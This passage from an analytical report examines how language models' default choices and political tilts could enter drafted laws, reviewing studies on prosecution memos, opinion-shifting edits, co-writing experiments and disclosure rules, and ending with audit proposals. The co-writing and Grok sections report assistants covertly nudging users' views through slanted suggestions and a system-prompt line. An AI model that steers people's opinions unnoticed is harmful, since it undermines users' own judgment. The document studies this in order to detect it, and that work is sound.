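A language model's default can also spread more widely than a model bill, which someone has to promote in each legislature. Language from Workday's model bill appeared in nine bills in a little over two years. A default can appear wherever people use the language model for drafting, without anyone promoting it. Its effect on each law may be much smaller than a lobbyist's, though, and officials who give detailed instructions will override many of the defaults.

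Lobbyists also disagree with each other. If the landlords' association sends the committee a draft that puts the hearing before the suspension, and a tenants' union sends one that puts the suspension first, the committee can see that the order is a choice. It could miss this if both groups start from the same model and neither changes the clause. How often this would happen depends on how similar the models' legal defaults are, which can't be inferred from the metaphors they write about time.

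When a clause comes from a lobbyist, a committee can call the lobbyist or the client to a hearing and ask why it is there. If the clause is instead a language model's accidental default, there may be nobody who chose it and can explain it. The council members who vote for the law are still responsible for it, but they can only defend choices they know about.

A model is easier to examine than a lobbyist in one respect, because the council could repeat its request and count how many drafts put the hearing first. The council would need the original prompt and the same version of the model for this to explain its own draft. Someone would also first have to suspect that the timing of the hearing was worth checking.

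## What evidence is there that models tilt legal and political text?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often a model puts a landlord's hearing before the suspension, which is what the council would need. Researchers have measured tilts in other kinds of text, and the kind closest to a lawyer's daily work is a memo about whether to charge someone with a crime.

### Memos that recommend prosecution

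After an arrest, an American prosecutor can charge the suspect, drop the case or offer *diversion*, usually a treatment or counselling programme instead of a trial. The law often permits all three, so the choice depends partly on values. Prosecutors often explain their choice in a memo, and companies already sell software that drafts these memos. One such company, ProsecutionAI, promises to cut a day of work to an hour.

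Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested how a model writes these memos. They took 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offences and made 30 versions of each, half about a Black man and half about a White man. They made a second set with a legal flaw added to every report. Eight of the flaws were minor, such as a small inconsistency, four were moderate, and eight were severe, meaning that a constitutional violation or a gap in the evidence undermined the whole case.

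GPT-3.5 Turbo read every version 30 times under each of four prompts, producing about 144,000 memos. Two prompts came from a prosecutor and two from a defence lawyer, and each had a short and a detailed prompt. The prosecutor's detailed prompt mentioned diversion and told the model to consider the office's limited resources. The model also scored each case, and on a 100-point scale anything above 50 favoured filing charges. The regression that Pulvino and colleagues report implies roughly these average scores:

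| Prompt | No planted flaw | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, from prosecutor | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| Short, from defence | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Detailed, from prosecutor | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Detailed, from defence | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |

Only a severe flaw combined with a detailed prompt brought the average score below 50. Changing the suspect's name and race moved the score by less than half a point, although Pulvino and colleagues had expected to find racial bias.

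The defence results are weaker evidence than they look, because those prompts asked the model to predict what the prosecutor would do, and a defence lawyer can expect charges without recommending them. The experiment also has no human comparison. Experienced prosecutors reading the same 20 reports might also have scored the sound cases at 80, or they might have sent most of the shoplifters to diversion.

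The planted flaws are better evidence, since any competent lawyer should lower the score when the case is flawed. In one memo, the model noted that the substance did not test positive for cocaine but still predicted that the prosecution would go ahead, which is close to a plain error. The scores mix errors like this with value choices, such as preferring charges to diversion in a sound case, and the value choices are the part of the result that matters for whether models shift the law's values unnoticed.

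Pulvino and colleagues also searched the memos for language about danger. With the detailed prompts, over 40 percent of the prosecutor's memos mentioned public safety, although the offences were generally non-violent and the reports gave no criminal history. But their keywords included "order" and "violate", which appear in many legal memos that have nothing to do with danger.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a newer one. Current models would probably notice a negative drug test, since GPT-5 followed the law in all of Posner and Saran's car accident cases. But charges and diversion are both lawful, so following the law would not settle the choice between them. Pulvino and colleagues suspect that the tilt comes from the written record, and newer models learn from much the same record. Charging documents assert guilt, more than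 nine in ten convictions come from guilty pleas, and a case that a prosecutor drops leaves little paperwork.

### What is reasonable?

Unlike Pulvino and colleagues' study, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* compared models' answers with people's. The researchers, from Duke University, recruited 500 people and asked about half of them for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the length of a traffic stop, and the rest for the ideal amount. Twenty-six models from six companies each answered the "reasonable" version 20 times, with instructions not to show any reasoning.

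Besides varying less than people's answers, the models' answers often suited the government or companies where the two groups differed.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
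| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

A difference like the one on detention could decide a case. If the government had held someone for 60 days, a judge who consulted a typical model would get the answer that this was reasonable, while most survey respondents would have called it far too long.

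Some models may have answered 90 days because US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final order. That answer makes sense as a statement of the law, but a court that wanted an independent view of what is reasonable would get the government's own deadline instead. The models disagreed with each other about detention much more than people did. They were nearly unanimous about how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, with most answering 24 hours, a common period in American landlord laws.

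Other answers do not fit the pattern. The models tended to set a lower price than people did for a permit to demonstrate in a city park, which favours protesters over the city. Their answers also allowed technology companies fewer data breaches. The researchers described the pattern after seeing the results, and they call it suggestive. A stronger test would record in advance which answer to each question favours the government or the company, then count how often the models lean that way.

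They also compared the models with groups of respondents across all 25 questions. The models' answers were closer to those of men, White people, people over 44 and people with degrees than to everyone else's. The differences were modest but appeared in every model family.

### Edits that were supposed to keep the meaning

An official who asks a model to tidy up a paragraph does not expect the paragraph's position to change. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of request on social media posts. They gave nine models posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics, and asked them to improve the post or write one based on the argument. They told the models to preserve the original voice and meaning.

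Software then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with examples whose position was known. If the original scored *x* and the model's version scored *y*, the bias of that edit is

β = y − x

Language models that edited posts nudged them towards gun control, legal marijuana and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty, according to a summary by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*. Models from different companies mostly agreed on the direction. The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's position, since the writer would be unlikely to publish those. The models moved supportive and hostile posts in the same direction. A general habit of writing more forcefully would instead have made supportive posts more supportive and hostile posts more hostile,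 and the two shifts would have tended to cancel out.

Some of this may reflect a tendency toward positive wording rather than a political leaning. In one of the two collections, Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. But that tendency would not explain the shift against the death penalty.

The researchers also asked each model for its opinion directly. The answers were a poor guide to how the model would edit someone else's text. Stated opinion and editing bias had a correlation of 0.41, so one accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in the other. On atheism, the models expressed a favourable opinion but edited posts to be less favourable.

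To study how small edits add up, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a simple formula for one edit:

y = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν is the position that the model leaves unchanged, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original survives. In their simulations of social networks, small biases grew as people responded to each other's edited posts. The same formula gives a rough idea of what could happen to a legal text that several offices polish in turn. With *m* = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, a text that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.44 after one edit and to 0.56 after five. It would go from mildly against to mildly in favour without any single edit looking like a change of position.

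This is an illustration, and the evidence behind it concerns posts of a few sentences on subjects like abortion. Statutes leave less room for a change of tone, and a lawyer may restore a word that an edit removed. But a small change matters more in a statute than in a post, because replacing "may" with "shall" creates a duty.

### Text that politicians have already used

The studies discussed so far all ran models on test material. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker looked at text that members of Congress had submitted. Decker first ran the Congressional Record and every bill from the two most recent Congresses through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

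Pangram classed about 3 percent of floor speeches and 26 percent of extensions of remarks (statements that members add to the record without delivering them) as largely AI-written. Decker had Claude rate the texts on five scales, including how conservative or liberal they were on social issues. In both parties, the AI-written texts were more socially progressive than the others, even after he allowed for each member's own ideology. The difference was about 30 percent of the gap between the average Democratic text and the average Republican text.

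Staff could produce the same result by using AI more for some topics than for others. If an office has a chatbot write its statement for Women's History Month but writes its speeches on border security by hand, the AI-written texts would score as more progressive even though the model had changed nobody's position. Decker attributes the difference partly to this kind of selection and partly to the models' writing style. Claude, itself a language model, scored the texts and may have responded to a style that resembles its own.

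Decker first reported in the post that staff take their AI habits with them when they change offices, but he withdrew that result after finding a statistical mistake. The finding about ideology stands, though it is a first pass by one person, who hopes to turn it into a paper.

In bills, the difference was smaller and seemed to come from resolutions rather than substantive legislation. Decker concludes that AI has not influenced legislation so far. But his method could easily miss the influence that matters most here. A clause that makes tenants prove their case would hardly change the political score of a 40-page bill, and a bill with one AI-written clause would probably count as human-written.

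Use of models in parliaments is also growing outside the United States. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a detector on older parliamentary texts and model-written versions of them. They applied it to written statements in the British parliament and members' motions in the Swedish one, and found a steady rise in undisclosed AI text from 2022 onwards. They did not measure which values the text carried, so the result shows how much text models could have tilted, but not whether they did.

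### Do political questionnaires predict what a model writes?

Far more studies have measured models' political opinions than their legal writing. Most of the opinion studies report that chatbots lean left of centre, and people often cite this as evidence that AI-drafted laws would too. Lucau and Voicu object that these studies use questionnaires designed for people rather than the work that practitioners ask models to do. Their own Romanian test found that invented reasons were a bigger problem than ideology.

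Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, showed that how liberal or conservative a model looks depends heavily on whom it is compared with. They asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, to decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases as justices, and to answer 46 survey questions as voters. Compared with members of Congress, the models looked moderate on the main scale that separates the parties, and liberal on civil rights. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative models when voting on bills and among the most liberal when answering the survey.

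Averages also hid large differences between topics. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. About half of the positions that models took in the survey were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3 percent were to the right of the average strong Republican.

Aldahoul and colleagues then tested whether talking to a model changes people's views. It did when the researchers had told the model to argue for one side, but they found no effect from ordinary conversations. This is reassuring about chatbots as a source of political advice but less so about drafting, because once a legislature passes a clause, it takes effect whether or not it persuades anyone.

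The strongest challenge to the questionnaires comes from Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals several times a year. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) first gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections. The models agreed most with the left-wing parties. He then gave leading models the government's summaries of 48 referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Eight models gave usable results, and the majority voted most like the centre and centre-right parties.

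| | Questionnaire | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 66 | 8 |
| Task | 67 policy questions, four possible answers | 48 proposals, yes or no |
| Parties the models agreed with most | Social Democrats and Greens | The Centre and the Liberals |

Two of the models, Grok and Mistral, rejected most of the 48 proposals. Grok supported 3 and Mistral 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler calls this aversion to change. It may explain part of the move to the centre, because a model that rejects most proposals will disagree more with left-wing parties, which tend to recommend change more often.

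Barmettler also reports that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. This claim is less certain because, with only eight models, a correlation had to be about 0.74 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The models may also have remembered some results from news coverage, since GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 47 of the 48 votes, but remembering the outcomes would not by itself explain which parties the models agreed with.

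*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' positions on real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments with the parties' votes. The models leaned to the centre-left, even when the researchers reworded the prompts. The centrist Swiss result may therefore depend on the particular proposals, or on the government summaries that described them.

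Asking models to write is closer to legal drafting than asking them to vote. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of real writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues. They tested eight models from late 2024 and counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts took the same position. Every model had a default stance on at least 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 issues, neutral on 69 and clearly positive or negative on 111. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence. On 20 issues with matching opinion polls, all the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

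Before Sweden's 2026 election, a Swedish team had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 issues, from analyses to opinion pieces, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The texts did not favour any party and mostly fell near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, differing from the others on migration, crime and gender.

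The American and Swedish results may be compatible. Tax-funded health care for everyone is a mainstream position in Sweden but a left-wing one in the United States, so the same essay supporting it could count as centrist in one country and progressive in the other. A drafting office would have to decide whose political center to use as a baseline before it could call a model biased.

A score near the middle can also mean that a model's answers don't depend on the questions. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 variations each of the Political Compass, a popular online test. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the results. When the researchers vary the order of the options, a model that answers at random or always picks the first option listed scores at the exact centre on average.

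A questionnaire can show that a model has political tendencies, but it is weak evidence of what the model will write. The best direct comparison of the two is the editing experiment, which found a correlation of 0.41. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for legal clauses.

### Why the tilts point in different directions

GPT-3.5 favoured prosecutors, the models in the Duke study favoured governments and companies, and many chatbots give progressive answers in surveys. These results are compatible because a model need not show the same political position in every task. People don't either, and there is even less reason to expect it of models.

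One cause is that different tasks draw on different texts. A model asked for a charging memo draws on the writing of prosecutors, who have already decided to charge someone. Its answers about gun control draw on essays and comment threads, and are also shaped by further training. Aldahoul and colleagues found that three models' survey answers were mostly near the political centre before that training and close to those of strong Democrats after it. Training that changes a model's answers to political questions does not necessarily change how it drafts a charging memo.

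A model's political leaning can also vary by issue. Barmettler cites Ceron and colleagues, who found that models leaned left on the environment and welfare and right on law and order. A model with that pattern would seem progressive in most surveys and still recommend criminal charges. A model that resists change can look left-wing or right-wing depending on which law is already in force. In a country with strict gun laws, it would defend gun control.

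The company that runs a service can also change the direction of the tilt. Tsirtsis and colleagues used instructions published by X to rebuild a feature on the site that has Grok explain other people's posts. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers removed the instructions one at a time and traced the difference to a single line, which told Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary" and did not mention abortion. X chose the line deliberately, but it is unknown whether anyone there expected this effect.

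These tilts give conflicting predictions for the council's landlord law. A model tilted toward public authorities might write Draft B, in which an inspector's report is enough to suspend a licence. So might a model tilted toward the views of a strong Democrat, because Draft B protects tenants. A model tilted toward businesses would be more likely to write Draft A. Even after reading all these studies, the council would have to test its own model on its own clause. It could not correct the draft by assuming that the model leans left and adjusting to the right.

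### Has a model changed the values of an enacted law?

No known study has shown that a language model changed the values of an enacted law. The Next Web's account of Congress concerns drafts that reach the legislative lawyers, not enacted statutes. Decker's analysis covers proposed bills, most of which never become law. The experiments with memos, posts and referendums did not involve legislation that anyone was going to enact.

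The Porto Alegre ordinance comes closest to showing that a model tilted a law, because the council passed a text that ChatGPT had written from a 49-word prompt. Comparing the ordinance with the prompt shows what the model added. But an addition shifts the law's values only if the council members would have chosen differently, and nobody seems to have asked them. They may have read the extra provisions and liked them. The council didn't know about ChatGPT when it voted, so it had no particular reason to record which provisions it had considered.

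The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that a model has never shifted a law's values. To prove a case, a researcher would need the original instruction, the model's draft, the final law and some record of what the responsible people wanted. Few staff in Congress admit to using AI for drafting. A rule can also take years to reach a court, and by then the agency may have deleted the prompt that produced a disputed clause.

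## Would reviewers notice a tilt, and do the rules make them look?

Questioning a clause before a vote is easier than reconstructing its origin years later, when the prompt may be gone. Guidance on AI in government usually relies on a person to review the model's work. What that person can catch depends on whether they have something to compare the draft with.

| Problem in the draft | What a reviewer can compare it with |
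|---|---|
| Citation to a case that does not exist | A legal database |
| Amendment to the wrong section of a statute | The statute |
| Clause that contradicts the instruction | The instruction |
| Missing exemption or right to sue | Other possible drafts, if someone thinks of them |
| Definition of "unsafe" that covers only buildings | What the committee members had in mind |

A clerk can find a fake citation in minutes, but Draft A of the landlord law has no such error. Its sentence "Only the Department may enforce this section" looks routine. A reviewer has to know that the law could have let tenants sue before asking why it doesn't.

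Because a model writes complete clauses, it is also hard for reviewers to see which decisions nobody has made. Reviewers have little time to look for them, particularly in a busy office like the one that drafts bills for the US House.

### Writing with a slanted model

The best evidence on whether people notice a tilt comes from experiments in which they write with a model's help. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it suggest arguments for social media to one group and against it to the other.

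People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good for society. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of unaided writers.

Laziness explains only part of this. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the model. On a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), the assistant shifted the posts of the fastest writers by 0.38 and those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. This suggests that a tight deadline increases the shift and that a longer one would not eliminate it, but people chose their own pace, so the comparison does not prove that extra time would halve the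 effect.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those who probably agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who probably disagreed with it. More than half of the second group considered the suggestions balanced and reasonable. The grouping is approximate because the researchers asked about people's original opinions only after the task. Still, the difference gives a committee a practical reason to show a draft to someone who is likely to dislike it. A tenants' lawyer, for example, is more likely than a neutral proofreader to ask why Draft A puts the hearing first.

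The slant in this experiment was strong, since 86 percent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. Most of the tilts researchers have measured in ordinary models are much weaker. A weak tilt would presumably change people's writing less, but it would also be harder to notice.

Jakesch, Sterling Williams-Ceci and four colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. The biased assistant moved people's attitudes by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted even among the 30 percent or so who accepted none of its suggestions. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes changed less, so the information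 alone does not explain the effect.

The other experiment tested whether warnings help. It had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured their opinions weeks earlier. They warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the task and told others about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their opinions. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, the team had registered its plans for both experiments in advance. This makes the result on warnings more convincing. The experiments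 measured only short-term effects.

This result is a problem for review as well as drafting. If working with the model has changed the sponsor's view, the sponsor will say yes when the office shows them the finished draft and asks, "Is this what you wanted?" It would be safer to record what the sponsor wants before anyone uses the model. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. This protects only the points a person thinks of, so the record would not include an expiry date if the sponsor had never considered one.

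*Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that biased suggestions can change how people frame an issue as well as which side they take. It adds that researchers don't yet understand in detail how this happens as suggestions bring new ideas into a text. That gap matters for law because a suggestion can introduce a new idea, such as an exemption for small owners, without arguing for or against landlords.

Summaries can have a similar effect on people who never work on the draft. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants saw search results on four public issues, and some also saw a slanted AI summary. Their attitudes and policy support were closer to the summary's position than those of participants who saw no summary. A legislator who reads a summary of a 40-page bill is in a similar position, although a colleague from another party may point out what the summary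 omits.

### Deferring to a machine's answer

Automation bias can lead people to follow a bad suggestion, or to miss something because the machine did not flag it. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* connects automation bias with *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. A teacher who sees "AI content: 87%" before reading an essay may judge the essay by that number. A model's draft of a law could also be an anchor, because reviewers may adjust its clauses without considering a different kind of law.

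In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33 percent of the time. They kept their own answer the rest of the time, but they had formed it before seeing the algorithm's, and someone who starts from a model's draft has no earlier answer to keep.

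Other results are more encouraging. Participants in *Michael is better than Mehmet* reviewed an algorithm's ratings of job applicants, and those whose algorithm was biased corrected more ratings and were less satisfied with the final selection. Bias may be easier to see in a list of applicants, though, because a reviewer can notice that one group keeps getting lower scores, while a committee reviewing a single draft has no such pattern to notice.

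*Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reanalyses experiments in which people acting as jurors read criminal cases with conflicting recommendations from a judge and an AI system. Mitigating circumstances changed the sentences people chose, but the source of a recommendation had no significant effect. So there was no clear sign that people trust an AI more or less than a judge. The experiments do not show whether people ignored both recommendations or took both seriously.

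The participants in the faces, hiring, juror and co-writing studies were not judges or legislative drafters. Nobody seems to have given drafting lawyers a deliberately tilted bill to see whether they notice. Lawyers might do better, because they are used to asking how a clause could hurt a client. But legislative counsel are supposed to be neutral, so they have no landlord or tenant to protect, and a clause may look correct to them because it is common in other statutes.

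### Detecting that a model wrote the text

People are bad at recognising model-written text. In most of the earlier studies that Suvanto and colleagues review, human readers were right 50 to 55 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The detector that Suvanto and colleagues built for the British and Swedish parliaments looks for words and two-word phrases that models use more than people do. If a phrase occurs *c₁* times in the model-written training texts and *c₀* times in the human ones, its starting weight is

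w = (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀)

A phrase that occurs 90 times in model-written texts and 10 times in human ones starts with a weight of 0.8. Training then adjusts the weights. The detector adds up the weights of the phrases in a new text, plus a constant, and classifies the text as model-written if the total is zero or more.

The researchers ran the detector on 4,209 British written statements and 13,565 Swedish motions. The earliest predate ChatGPT, so any detections among those are almost certainly false alarms.

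| Texts that the detector flagged | Before ChatGPT | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| UK, whole text | 0.13% (2021) | 2.1% (to April 2026) |
| UK, at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, whole text | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The false alarms are too few to explain the latest figures, but they make the smaller changes harder to interpret. The figure for British paragraphs had already risen to 3.5 percent in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only that November, so part of the rise may come from changes in political vocabulary. In tests on single paragraphs, the detector wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of human-written British paragraphs and 4.3 percent of Swedish ones. To reduce such errors, the researchers used a stricter cut-off for paragraphs in the recent texts.

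Even a perfect detector would not find a tilt, because it measures vocabulary, and Drafts A and B use much the same vocabulary to opposite effect. A landlords' association could write Draft A by hand and pass the test, while a sponsor who compared ten options and had a model write up the chosen one would fail. The paragraph test also skips any paragraph with fewer than 30 words, so it would skip "This section expires five years after enactment" if that sentence were its own paragraph.

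### Parliamentary guidelines

In December 2024 the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU, 2024) published guidelines on AI, with example uses that include support for drafting bills and amendments. In the guidelines, the IPU recommends human oversight and transparency. It also tells parliaments to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used", as quoted by Suvanto and colleagues. In a checklist, the IPU advises parliaments to set rules for disclosing AI use in legislative work.

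None of this is binding. Suvanto and colleagues searched the recent British and Swedish texts for chatbot names and related terms, and found no text that disclosed the use of a model. Politicians have a reason not to disclose it, since nearly half the respondents in a British survey the researchers cite did not support members of parliament using AI assistants. According to Rabanos and Spaić, Ramiro Rosário, the councilman behind the Porto Alegre ordinance, said the proposal would not even have come to a vote if he had revealed ChatGPT's role.

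A label might have led the other council members to read that ordinance more carefully, but it would not have identified the points Rosário had left open. If a label gives the tool and version but not the prompt, readers cannot tell which decisions were the sponsor's and which were the model's. A more useful note for the landlord law would list the committee's instructions and the points those instructions did not cover, starting with the timing of the hearing.

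### The EU's rules for courts

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including systems intended to help judicial authorities interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of tools that are high-risk under this rule and tools that are not.

| Tool for a court | Treatment |
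|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasons | High-risk |
| Finds precedents for the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Searches case law and summarises published decisions | Exempt |
| Improves the style of a judge's draft without changing the content | Exempt |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside the class |

The exemption for style assumes that a model can improve the wording without changing the content. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models often shifted the position expressed in social media posts, even when instructed to preserve the meaning. Judgments are a different kind of text, and judges may check edits more closely than people who post online. But a court that buys an editing tool should test whether it preserves meaning before relying on it.

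The examples do not include a tool for drafting legislation, and a parliament is not a judicial authority, so the landlord committee's software would probably fall outside the class. Yet the text it drafts would bind every landlord in the city, while a judgment usually binds only the parties. A general chatbot may also fall outside the class, even when a judge uses it, because the class depends on a system's intended purpose.

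The rules for this class will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated to October 2026). The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will then require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. That is sensible, but the co-writing experiments give little reason to think that awareness alone will protect a judge.

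### US rules on neutral models

An executive order of July 2025 set two principles, which it calls truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that US federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies operate, explained how to apply them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

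The word "intentionally" excludes most of the ways a value choice could enter a draft unnoticed. If a vendor secretly told its software to protect landlords, the rule might apply, but only if choosing whether a hearing comes before or after a suspension counts as ideological. If the model put the hearing first because most licensing laws in its training data do, no developer would have broken the rule.

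Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, user guides, and a way for users to send feedback. They may also ask for the system prompt, the results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made. The optional items would be more likely to expose a hidden preference for landlords, but even a bias test might miss it. OMB's example of such a test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, and few people would consider the burden of proof at a licensing hearing a political topic.

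Agencies must also let staff report outputs that violate the principles. This works for blatant violations, such as a model refusing to describe one party's policy. It works for a subtle slant only if users notice it, and most participants in the co-writing experiments did not notice the model's slant.

The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its purchasing staff in May. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, issued its own contract terms for AI on October 1 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and they took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of an earlier version, including the neutrality principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns,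 comments show*). OMB's memo covers executive agencies, not Congress, the courts or city councils, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Court review of agency rules

Of the present rules, ordinary US administrative law is the most likely to expose an unnoticed drafting choice, although Congress wrote it long before language models existed. An agency must usually publish a proposed rule, respond to public comments and explain its final decision. A court can strike down the rule as arbitrary and capricious if the agency "entirely" failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, a Supreme Court standard quoted in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026).

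Suppose a federal housing agency proposed Draft A as a regulation. Tenants' groups could object that people would have to live with dangerous wiring until the hearing. The agency would have to answer, so an official would have to think about a choice the model had made. If the agency ignored the objection, the groups could sue. The process puts the draft in front of people who have a reason to dislike it and a right to a reply, as the co-writing evidence suggests it should.

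It has gaps, however. Commenters can object only to what they notice, and they too will find a missing safeguard hard to notice. The agency could also have a model write the reply. A model can easily produce a plausible reason for holding the hearing first, and a court that finds the reason adequate may never learn that no official had thought of it.

Ascher argues that an agency breaks the law if it only proofreads a model's output, because officials must confirm the reasoning for themselves. He notes that courts have long insisted that responsibility for a policy stays "with the agency rather than the computer". He calls the argument reasonable but untested. To win with it, a challenger would probably need evidence of how the agency used the model, so he urges advocates to press the Department of Transportation to disclose its use of AI.

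None of this applies to statutes. A US court can strike down a statute for violating the Constitution, but not because the legislature failed to consider or explain a clause. If the city council enacted Draft A as a local law, a tenant could not normally overturn it by showing that no member had considered the timing of the hearing.

### Whose intention should a court look for?

When a clause is unclear, courts often ask what its author intended. Rabanos and Spaić explain that, for many legal theorists, making law at all requires the intention of an identifiable author with authority. ChatGPT had no intention when it wrote the Porto Alegre ordinance. Rosário did have one when he wrote his 49-word prompt, but he was one of 35 council members, and the others did not know about the prompt.

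Rabanos and Spaić think that law can do without such an intention. Customary law makes their view easier to accept, because custom grows out of many acts that nobody meant as lawmaking. A more cautious view is that the council members supplied the necessary intention when they voted to make the text law, whoever had written it. Courts have long treated lobbyists' drafts in roughly this way, and it would be odd to give the prompt more weight than a lobbyist's private letter.

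The vote makes the text law, but the council had no intention on points that no member considered, and a court that claimed to find one would be inventing it. The court could rely on the ordinary meaning of the words or on the law's general purpose, which may lead to different results. In the case of the landlord who threatens tenants in a well-maintained building, a judge who follows the words of Draft A would find that the city cannot suspend the licence, since the *property* endangers nobody. A judge who gives more weight to purpose might point out that the committee wanted to deal with unsafe *landlords*, but would have to stretch the text a long way to cover threats.

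If the judge follows the words, the model's definition decides the case although nobody chose it. A judge who looks for the purpose instead may be relying on evidence that a model also wrote. In Porto Alegre, ChatGPT wrote both the ordinance and its justifications, so a judge who read the justifications to find out what the council wanted would learn only what ChatGPT had written. Notes that the members made before they saw any draft would be better evidence, if anyone had kept them.

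## Which audits would catch a tilt?

Notes that committee members make before they see a draft can help a court years later, but they are more useful right away, when an auditor can compare them with the draft and look for provisions nobody asked for. Other audits test the model instead of a single draft, by giving it many instructions and counting what it writes.

### Listing what the draft added

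A lawyer who did not work on the draft compares it with the instruction, starting by listing the decisions in the instruction. The landlord committee had made only three: the city can suspend licences, the law is about unsafe landlords, and the process must be fair. The lawyer then marks every provision that goes beyond these decisions, writes an alternative that would also fit the instruction, and notes who would gain from each version. The sponsor chooses between them, and the office files the choice with the bill.

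For Draft A, the list would run from the hearing before suspension to the expiry date. For Draft B, it would probably miss the two choices the draft makes by omission, about small owners and an end date. A standing checklist helps catch such omissions. For every regulatory bill, the office could ask whom the bill covers, who has to prove what, when a decision takes effect, who can sue and when the law ends.

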